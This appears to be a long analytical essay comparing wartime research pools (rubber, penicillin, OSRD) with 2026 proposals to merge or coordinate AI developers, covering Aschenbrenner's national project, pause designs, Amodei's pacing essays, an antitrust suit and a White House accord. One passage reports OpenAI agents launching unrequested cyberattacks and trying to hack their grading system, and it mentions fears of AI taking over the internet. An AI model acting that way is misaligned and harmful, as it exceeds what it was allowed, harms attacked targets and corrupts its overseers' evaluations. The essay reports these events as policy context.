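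The Justice Department sued in 1947. Kodak spent $15 million on color film research between 1921 and 1948, more than $3 million of it in 1948 alone. In 1950 it introduced a single-strip film with grain fine enough for commercial filmmakers, and an improved version in 1952 met the major Hollywood studios' standards. The share of American films made in color rose from 20 percent in 1950 to 58 percent in 1954. Competition from television may have contributed to the switch to color, but it doesn't explain why Kodak's research increased in 1948, right after the lawsuit.

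The 14 percent figure does not apply to the wartime pools, because the GR-S and penicillin agreements both provided for licenses to outside companies, which removed much of the threat of lawsuits that kept outsiders away in the 1930s. The color film case is more relevant, since it involved two capable rivals that had been racing toward the same invention and slowed down once they were partners. Goodrich similarly did not pursue cold rubber while its contract required it to share.

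The sewing machine pool of 1856 to 1877, the first in American history, offers better evidence on what members do. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2009) found that patenting fell, especially among members. The number of stitches a machine could sew per minute also improved more slowly until the pool dissolved. One industry is a small sample, but stitches per minute measure technical progress directly, so changes in companies' patenting habits cannot explain the slowdown.

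### OSRD contracts and later invention by region

Gross and Sampat collected the records of all OSRD contracts from the National Archives. They found that the agency's work influenced the direction of American invention after the war and helped technology hubs grow around the country.

Ten states received 90 percent of the money. Radar and rockets were the two largest divisions outside medicine, and most of their funding went to MIT and Caltech. MIT's radar laboratory employed more than 4,000 people at its peak.

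The OSRD looked for the most capable researchers, so many of its contracts went to places that would probably have done well anyway. To measure what the contracts added, an economist has to compare these places with others that had similar prospects, but few places in 1940 had prospects like MIT's.

Even a perfect comparison would mainly measure the effects of public spending. A laboratory of 4,000 people trains engineers and attracts suppliers whether or not rival companies exchange anything. Engineers who had worked together on radar could later take their know-how to different companies, a form of sharing that doesn't require a pool. So the regional findings are good evidence that a wartime research effort can have lasting benefits, but only weak evidence about agreements between competitors, such as those in rubber.

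These findings are even weaker evidence for putting everyone in one laboratory, because the OSRD often paid competing groups to try different approaches to the same problem, especially in medicine. It passed information between projects when one group's results could help another, but it did not make the groups follow one plan.

### Wartime medical research

The OSRD's Committee on Medical Research combined funding with organized sharing. It held meetings of investigators, circulated their progress reports and dropped projects that were going badly. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) follows the effects up to 1970.

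They used software to sort 590 of the committee's contracts and 5.5 million scientific publications into the subject headings that medical libraries use. They then compared subjects that had received a contract with those that had not. The whole program cost about $21 million.

Research grew most in subjects that scientists had barely studied before the war. Annual publications on them rose by 50 to 100 percent, and the increase lasted until at least 1970. Research on well-established subjects also grew during the war, but by 1970 it had fallen back to its 1940 level. Both basic and clinical research grew, although the committee had mostly wanted practical results.

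Drug development followed a similar pattern. Relative to other types of drug, those the committee had supported produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than during the war. Companies that had taken part in the wartime program also increased their lead over other companies by almost one new drug a year. Their patents began to cite scientific papers much more often.

The company results are harder to interpret. The twelve wartime contractors introduced an average of 3 new drugs each between 1940 and 1945, against 0.7 for other companies. Between 1956 and 1960, they averaged 10.5, against 1.5. The contractors' output grew faster, but they had started far ahead, and the government had chosen many of them for their experience. Companies with good chemists were better placed to benefit from postwar science, with or without the wartime program. After penicillin became cheap, the prospect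 of patenting new antibiotics gave these companies another reason to invest.

Gross and Sampat tested whether war alone had drawn scientists to these subjects. They ran a similar comparison for the First World War, when the government had no program of this kind, using the subjects in a 1918 Red Cross manual on war medicine. They found little sign of lasting growth in those subjects. This is evidence that military demand was not enough by itself, though scientists in 1918 also had fewer promising leads to follow than scientists in 1945. The results for the Second World War also held when they accounted for which subjects the National Institutes of Health funded after the war.

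It is much harder to separate the effect of money from the effect of sharing, because the committee usually gave a subject both at once. Subjects that received more money grew more, which suggests that money mattered, but larger programs may also have had more meetings and reports. Gross and Sampat credit the way the committee connected laboratory science with testing and manufacturing. They rely mostly on historical accounts for that explanation, because their statistics cannot show which part of the program caused the growth.

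The committee's malaria division received the most money, $4.8 million, and its researchers screened more than 14,000 compounds in a closely coordinated search. Yet the little-studied subjects it funded showed no lasting growth in publications. The work on synthetic antibiotics and hormones had by far the largest effect, even though chemists found no practical way to synthesize penicillin during the war. These differences suggest that funding and coordination did not guarantee results, and that much depended on whether a field had discoveries within reach.

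The rubber program might allow a better test, because the GR-S exchange ended in 1946 and the butadiene exchange in 1952, while the operators' fixed fees stayed much the same in both fields. An economist could compare how companies' patenting changed in the two fields after 1946. The clearest evidence would come from 1946 to 1949, before Rubber Reserve began to restore some of the sharing. Three years is a short time for research to produce patents, but the comparison would separate the effect of sharing from the effect of wartime money.

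## Proposals to bring rival AI developers together under government

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable American AI models and compete for customers, researchers and chips. Since 2024 several writers and one official commission have proposed or predicted a national AI project under the American government, and some expect it to merge these companies. Others think a merger would be dangerous or unnecessary. In 2026 the companies asked for more legal freedom to cooperate, though for a narrower purpose.

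### What the companies could combine

An AI developer has four things its rivals would like to have: staff who know how to train large models, computing power, model weights, and research secrets, such as training methods that produce a better model from the same chips. The computing power comes from specialized chips in data centers, which the developer owns or rents from cloud companies. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file.

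The proposals differ in how much of this they would combine.

| Arrangement | What the companies combine | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Staff, computing power, models and research secrets | Possibly the products they sell to the public |
| Pooled computing power | Chips and data centers | Staff and secrets, if the companies take turns |
| Shared safety program | Some researchers, and access to one another's models for testing | Most research, and all products |
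| Exchange of findings | Reports on failures, risks and safety methods | Everything else |

Suppose three companies each have 100,000 chips. By pooling them, they could train a far larger model than any of them could train alone in the same time. But all three would depend on that model, so any flaw in it would affect them all. They could instead take turns using all 300,000 chips and keep their methods private, but they would have to agree on the order.

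A shared safety program seems the easiest for rivals to accept, because each could keep its commercial research to itself. But safety research is hard to separate from commercial research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company that shares its safety work may give away part of its lead.

Companies could also keep their own staff, chips and secrets and agree only to limit how fast they improve their models. Most of the legal argument in 2026 was about such agreements.

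### Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a full merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to be close to superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, before the end of the decade. He thought the US government would react slowly at first and then suddenly, as it had to COVID-19, and that a government project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

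In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. The AI companies, the large cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, so the researchers would not have to become government employees. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to agree "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", much as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. His quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest that he doubted they would have much choice.

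He gave several reasons for the merger:

- Superintelligence would decide military contests, so no government would leave it to a startup.
- A private company could not protect its models from Chinese spies, who could steal the weights and with them the whole American lead.
- Competition would push companies to rush past safety problems. A single project with a clear lead could afford to spend some of it on delay.
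- Elected governments have courts, laws and long-established habits that restrain their use of force. A chief executive with a superintelligent system would have nothing comparable.

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting the project rather than recommending it, but he also calls it "the only sane" option, so readers can fairly treat it as a proposal. He is not confident that officials would run the project well, and he expects them to be late and clumsy, as they were with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full American effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner therefore wants officials to start early, because merging the companies and securing their work would take a couple of years.

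He would let the companies in the project use the technology in civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He does not specify how the companies would divide ownership of their joint inventions or on what terms they would join. Those questions took up most of the wartime contracts, and the companies' lawyers would presumably raise them at the outset.

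### A commission's call and the designs that followed

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans at every kind of mental work. Three months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

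The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to give AI a high priority for defense supplies. These requests were more modest than the single secret laboratory that its comparison suggests. The government could carry out both without merging any companies. It could pay three rivals to pursue the same goal separately while each kept its secrets.

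Two works from 2025 looked more closely at how a central project might operate. In April, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on interviews with more than a hundred specialists. They focused mainly on protecting such a project from foreign spies and saboteurs, but also considered who would control a superintelligence once it was built.

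Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the government has already taken direct control of AGI development and takes no position on whether it should. Her main concern is that the project be able to stop. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Both the leaders and the technical staff could call an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent process, with a representative to keep them anonymous.

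The commission's program would exist to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an American project to keep its rivals from getting AGI first, but she would have its leaders give up on building AGI quickly if they found they could not do it safely. Each line of safety research within the project would have its own team. The teams would meet regularly to compare results and would merge only if one direction looked especially promising.

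Her most important legal suggestion, made in a footnote, is that the Defense Production Act may let the President make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and control how suppliers distribute scarce materials and facilities. If the government claimed most of the advanced chips, nobody outside the project could train a leading model, and the government would not have to take over any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. These powers, unlike section 708 on voluntary agreements, are temporary and due to expire on December 11, 2026.

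### Would a merger provoke other countries?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would probably fail because China would try to stop it.

Their reasoning starts from the same premise as Aschenbrenner's, that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. A country about to fall behind would fear being dominated, and would also fear that its rival might lose control of the system and harm everyone. It would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded. It could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and in the worst case it could bomb the data centers, which are too large and use too much electricity to hide. The three men call the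 resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already restrains any country that makes an open bid for dominance.

Aschenbrenner replies that China will race and steal no matter what the United States does. He would protect the data centers against attack and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt that a rival would rely on such an offer, because the rival could not enforce the bargain once the United States had won.

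Their objection is persuasive against a declared race for dominance, but less clearly so against merging companies. If China would attack a government project that was months from superintelligence, it should also want to attack a private company in the same position. A merger might make things worse by revealing what the United States intended. But it could also make a deal easier, because the government could promise to stop a single project and then stop it, whereas a president negotiating for four competing companies would first have to get them all to comply. Much depends on whether the project is meant for racing, as the commission wanted, or for keeping the option to pause.

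### Who would control a single project?

Supporters and opponents of a merger both worry about concentrated power, but they fear different people. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. He points out that the special governance structures AI companies set up collapsed at their first test.

The opposing argument is that rival companies check one another. If one company misused its best model today, others would have models nearly as good to defend against it. After a merger there would be only one leading system, and whoever controlled the project would have no equal in the country. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, makes this argument and concludes that combining the projects would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

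Government control of AI could still leave decisions to one person. As Gibbons notes, an American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits on first use. Gibbons compares the president's authority with that of AI companies' chief executives, who also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people.

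Aschenbrenner proposes some checks, including Senate confirmation for the project's main officials and a role for allied democracies. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is a stronger check because it could block the project's leaders. But Congress would have to create the board before the merger, because a project that already controlled the most powerful technology in the country would be well placed to refuse new supervision.

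Some critics on the left want public ownership because they distrust the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the American left to aim to expropriate the AI industry, not to rescue its owners from losses. He calls the industry deeply dangerous and increasingly entangled with the security agencies. Expropriation would be much more hostile than a joint venture with defense contracts, so it would be harder to get the companies to cooperate.

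### What competition contributes

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that competition among companies shows which ideas work. Companies try different products and methods, most fail, and nobody can pick the winners beforehand. If the government owned or directed AI developers, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and political pressure would influence both choices. He also worries about free speech, since AI systems increasingly handle information. He would deal with AI's risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

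Aschenbrenner accepts much of this about ordinary technology, and says he applied the same view to AI until he worked at an AI company. He and Thierer disagree about whether faster progress is good. Thierer values competition because it speeds up invention, but Aschenbrenner thinks that in the last stage before superintelligence, the same speed will make companies careless.

Thierer's argument is most convincing for the uses of AI, where millions of customers can tell a good product from a bad one. It is weaker for the risk that a developer loses control of a system, because customers do not bear all the harm and may not notice the danger until it is too late. But competition could help safety research, because nobody yet knows which approach will work. A merger that left only one approach would rely on its managers having chosen correctly. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate research teams are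 meant to avoid this, although teams that share an employer and a budget may come to think alike.

### The government as a customer

The US government could keep buying AI from several competing companies, as it does with aircraft, and may not need to merge or own them. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced separate contracts, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company kept its models and its secrets, and the department could compare what it received.

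Aschenbrenner's own comparison fits this outcome well. He suggests that AI companies might deal with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and those two companies remain separate rivals while working on defense projects.

The companies' size is another reason to expect the government to be a customer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's plans for going public pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying just these two at those prices would cost around $3.4 trillion. A joint venture could avoid the purchase, but shareholders would still expect compensation if the government cut off the commercial business that made their shares valuable.

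A customer has limited influence, however. The Defense Department can refuse to buy a model it considers unsafe, but the company can still sell it to everyone else. A purchase also does not entitle the department to know how the company trained the model, or to make the company wait before training the next one. Buying AI may be enough if the main concern is military access, but it would do little about a race between the companies.

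Some proposals would give the government shares in AI companies, an approach somewhere between buying the companies and merging them. Senator Bernie Sanders argued in 2026 that the public should own half of the large AI companies. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea in July of giving the government 5 percent of each leading company. Thierer cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) suggests that Anthropic had held no such talks by early July.

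These plans would share money but would not require the companies to share research. A small government stake would probably change little about how the companies behave. But a government that owned half of every company would gain nothing when one took business from another, so it might come to prefer that they compete less.

### Amodei asks for a narrow waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within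 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law was an obstacle to the second step, because competitors would be agreeing on how fast to improve their products. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but said officials did not need to take part in them. He did not ask to merge with another developer or to pool computing power.

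Altman supported Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

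Altman's position made sense if the companies were exchanging safety methods, which antitrust law generally permits. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gave the companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implied. Altman's position was riskier if the companies were discussing how fast to release new models. The two men may have been talking about different activities, but a lawyer looking for an illegal agreement could easily treat their statements as one conversation.

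### The lawsuit

On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California, on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for the companies' chatbots. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of a subscription. The subscribers want triple damages, a court order and a jury trial.

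The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also alleges that the companies showed they knew of the legal risk by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one.

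The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may lobby for regulation or for an exemption. They object only to a joint decision, so the court will have to decide whether the companies agreed to anything. Several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since each company had its own reasons to worry about safety, and praise commits nobody to a schedule. Lehane's statement is more useful because it shows that the companies were in contact, but the subscribers would still need to show that the contact concerned the pace of development.

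Even a weak private suit is expensive to defend, and the threat of one could discourage companies from cooperating in legal ways. Private suits also complicate any request for government help, because a waiver would have to bar them as well as government suits.

### Why the waiver met resistance

Republicans and critics of the industry both opposed the waiver. President Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. In October the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the narrow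 waiver Amodei had described in public.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader has an interest in everyone slowing down together, because the others then have less chance to catch up, so Amodei may benefit even if he is sincere.

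The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically mixed group of antitrust specialists in November whether competitors who agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most did not want a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for rules that restrict competition.

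One respondent raised a harder legal problem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the companies could not justify a slowdown by proving that it made the public safer. They would have to argue that it helped competition or get a law passed to allow it.

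The Chamber gave no names or numbers, so the balance of opinion is uncertain. It also asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. A program in which rivals shared research would raise different questions, and the same experts might have worried less about it. A business review letter would not have stopped the September lawsuit either, because it states only what the Justice Department plans to do.

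### What the White House asked for

On September 29 President Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Basu reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

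This was far from the government project that Aschenbrenner had predicted for about this time. The government had brought the rivals together but asked each to supervise itself. His forecast could still come true, since its window runs to 2028 and he expected officials to hesitate until a crisis. But the companies had already had a serious incident by the autumn of 2026, and the White House had only asked for promises in response.

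Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". In November he turned from a waiver to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. On December 2, Mowshowitz (2026) went through each principle in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and noted that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

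A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If Congress set a speed limit on AI development, companies could follow it without making an agreement with their rivals. But Congress would have to choose the limit, and it would need people who understood the technology well enough to tell whether a company was complying.

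## How far the wartime record applies to AI

People who call for a national AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The rubber and penicillin programs are a closer match for most of the arrangements now under discussion, because the companies in them stayed separate and expected to compete again. But comparing a plan to any famous success can make it seem better tested than it is.

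Martin and Halina made this objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* around 2019, when such calls were already common. They list five differences. Physicists had worked out the basic science of the bomb before the project began. The remaining problem was narrow, and everyone would know when they had solved it. Refugees from Europe had joined American physicists, and the war let the government put nearly all of them to work on one goal. The project cost about $30 billion in today's money, a sum governments rarely spend on a single research effort in peacetime. Its scientists also feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

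Martin and Halina think AI is more like the electrical grid than a wartime research program. Private companies began building the grid piece by piece, people argued over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison fits the spread of AI through the economy quite well, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about the few companies that train the most capable models. The differences in money and basic science between AI and the wartime programs have also shrunk since 2019.

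A fair comparison would also include projects that failed. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) mentions one, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI. The agency wrongly thought the field was ready for a big engineering effort.

### Is there a known product to make?

The wartime programs scaled up production of things that already existed. Germans had made Buna S, a synthetic rubber, before the United States built its plants, and doctors had already treated patients with penicillin. AI developers are trying to make something nobody has made, so a critic could argue that pooling will help them as little as it helped the chemists who tried to synthesize penicillin.

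Levin and Maas offer a way to tell when extra money and people will speed up research. They define a problem's "surface area" as how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40 percent of national output on nuclear weapons and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet list the parts. By 1942 physicists knew that they had to separate isotopes, work the metals and shape the explosives. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway" and think a crash program works only once a field has reached it.

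The 2020 paper "Roadmap to a Roadmap" argued that AI had probably not reached the "runway", the stage at which a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly speed up progress toward artificial general intelligence. Part of its evidence was that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. Investors now supply far more than that, so by this test AI looks much closer to the runway. But investors can be mistaken, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was about machine intelligence in the 1980s.

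AI developers can also measure their progress by pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The score fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.16 a year, seven times as fast. A pool could work toward lower loss much as the penicillin makers worked toward higher yields.

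The penicillin makers, however, knew that they wanted more penicillin. A model's loss is only a rough guide to what it will be able to do, and does not measure whether it will do what people ask. In trying to make models do what people ask, AI researchers are more like the penicillin chemists of 1943, who did not know the structure of the molecule they were trying to build. Those chemists shared their mistakes about sulfur along with their discoveries, and a pool of safety researchers could settle on a wrong assumption in the same way. Pooling looks more useful for work that labs can already divide up, such as testing models for known kinds of bad behavior.

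### What makes up an AI company's lead

Rubber Reserve could collect patents because each one publicly described an invention and had an owner who could license it. AI companies rely much more on secret methods, skilled staff, chips and the models themselves than on patents. To decide what to pool, a government would need to know how much each of these contributes to a company's lead.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provides the best evidence from inside a company. Kaplan wrote that better methods, rather than more chips, account for most of the recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) had estimated that xAI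 used about 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, the largest training run Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025, so Anthropic evidently achieved greater capability with less computation.

The wartime record is a weaker guide to AI if methods matter most in AI development. A pool would then have to include methods to make much difference, and wartime governments were much worse at getting companies to share know-how than patents. An AI company also has more to lose by sharing. A tire maker that gave away a compounding recipe still had its factories and dealers, whereas an AI company that gave away its training methods might lose its lead within months.

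But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have ideas, and they need chips to find out which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labor here includes research that AI systems do. A lab would make progress about 1.8 times as fast if it tripled only its labor, about 1.6 times as fast if it tripled only its chips, and three times as fast if it tripled both. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on them.

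According to the formula, if three equal labs merged, the new lab would progress three times as fast as each had before. Three separate labs would each get the same benefit if they told one another everything and never repeated one another's work. A merger is therefore better than sharing only if it does something the formula leaves out. It might, for example, avoid duplicated work or get people to talk who would otherwise hold back.

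Pooling computing power would also let developers train larger models, and some methods give large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small developer that received this method from a pool would lack the computing power to benefit much from it, just as the British penicillin companies read American reports but had no tanks.

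Companies now use their own models to do research, so an unreleased model is part of a company's lead too. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because more productive researchers would also have given Anthropic a reason to add chips. If METR is right, access to a rival's best model would be worth more than access to its data centers. A model's weights are as easy to pass on as the penicillin strain was, but they are nearly the whole product, whereas the strain was only one of the things a drug company needed.

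A company's lead in AI may not last long even without a pool. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at an index that combines many tests of AI capability. On that index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and Anthropic moved ahead. The writer suspects that both companies gained from the same method, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, by sharing that method in 2024 OpenAI would have given up a lead of roughly a year, which is long in this industry but much shorter than the life of a patent.

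### Does the government have enough leverage?

The government paid for the rubber plants, owned them and bought their output, whereas AI companies have private customers and investors. Karpf notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Its 2025 contract with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million, about a ten-thousandth of the valuation Basu reported.

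These companies do not need public money to build on a wartime scale either. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year, a share that Berg and Ho put at $122 billion in 2025 terms. They projected that on existing trends, American spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year without a national project. Martin and Halina had thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, would spend so much on one technical goal. Private companies have split the money among several competing efforts, but each is enormous.

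Penicillin is a better precedent here than rubber. Most of the producers paid for their own plants, and the OSRD influenced them by offering British research and by threatening their access to equipment. The government could offer AI companies some protection from antitrust suits and help with security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their weights. Both offers would be valuable, but neither seems likely to persuade a company to give its best methods to a competitor.

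The government has not tried very hard so far. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* added that officials were considering whether to give it legal force.

Unlike a rubber plant, a researcher can resign, so compulsion could also drive away the people the government most wanted. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because they admired one of its responsible practices. Some of them might leave if the government merged their company with one they had turned down. The war made it much easier to direct scientists, and Martin and Halina doubt that a modern government could expect the same obedience.

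### Speed or time?

Wartime officials wanted as much rubber and penicillin as possible, as soon as possible. Tire makers did not worry that a rival would make rubber too fast, whereas AI developers do worry about one another's speed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused training its models after its agents' cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. Altman later said that developers might have to slow down so that society had time to prepare. The dilemma in the title is that every company might prefer a general slowdown, but a company that slows down alone falls behind.

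A pool that succeeded by the wartime measure could therefore do harm. Berg and Ho estimated that putting American computing power under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much as it had, which alone would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety. A merger might eliminate about as much time as he hopes to gain.

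Berg and Ho's estimate concerns the size of training runs, and if Kaplan is right about methods, a run several times larger may matter less than it once did. But a merged project would also have more chips for experiments, so it would probably still make faster progress.

Supporters of a merger can reply that a single project would not have to move as fast as it could, as Aschenbrenner argued when he proposed using part of a lead for delay. Whether it would hold back depends on who is in charge, and here Martin and Halina do see a likeness to the Manhattan Project. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and foresaw much of the arms race that followed. Officials used the bomb anyway. Researchers who joined a national AI project to make it safer might have just as little say over how the government used the result.

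Sharing rules like those in the rubber program would be an unreliable way to slow the advance of AI capabilities. Solo complained that the rules gave companies no reason to invent, which somebody who wants slower progress might see as an advantage. But General Tire responded to a duty to share by taking its best idea to Canada. And if the same contract covered safety research, companies would have less reason to do safety research too.

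### Developers outside the pool

American rubber plants were useful whatever anyone else produced, but an agreement to slow AI development works only if the developers outside it also slow down or are too far behind to matter. Felstead (2026) explains in Lawfare that Anthropic set demanding conditions for a pause, requiring several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months, and none did.

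Wartime companies had some protection from outsiders because published papers were not enough to make penicillin. Some AI developers, however, release their models' weights for anyone to download. An outsider then has a working model as well as a description of one, and can train it further.

The next day, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's figures make this problem look worse. One proposal for an international agreement would let developers publish their methods while inspectors watched every group of chips large enough to use them. Watching every such group is much harder if 10²⁶ calculations are enough. By Berg and Ho's arithmetic, about 9,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that many in 100 days, and they expected the United States to have the equivalent of 27 million by the end of 2027. Another commenter replied that Kaplan was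 describing most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and that its most capable ones may have needed more calculations.

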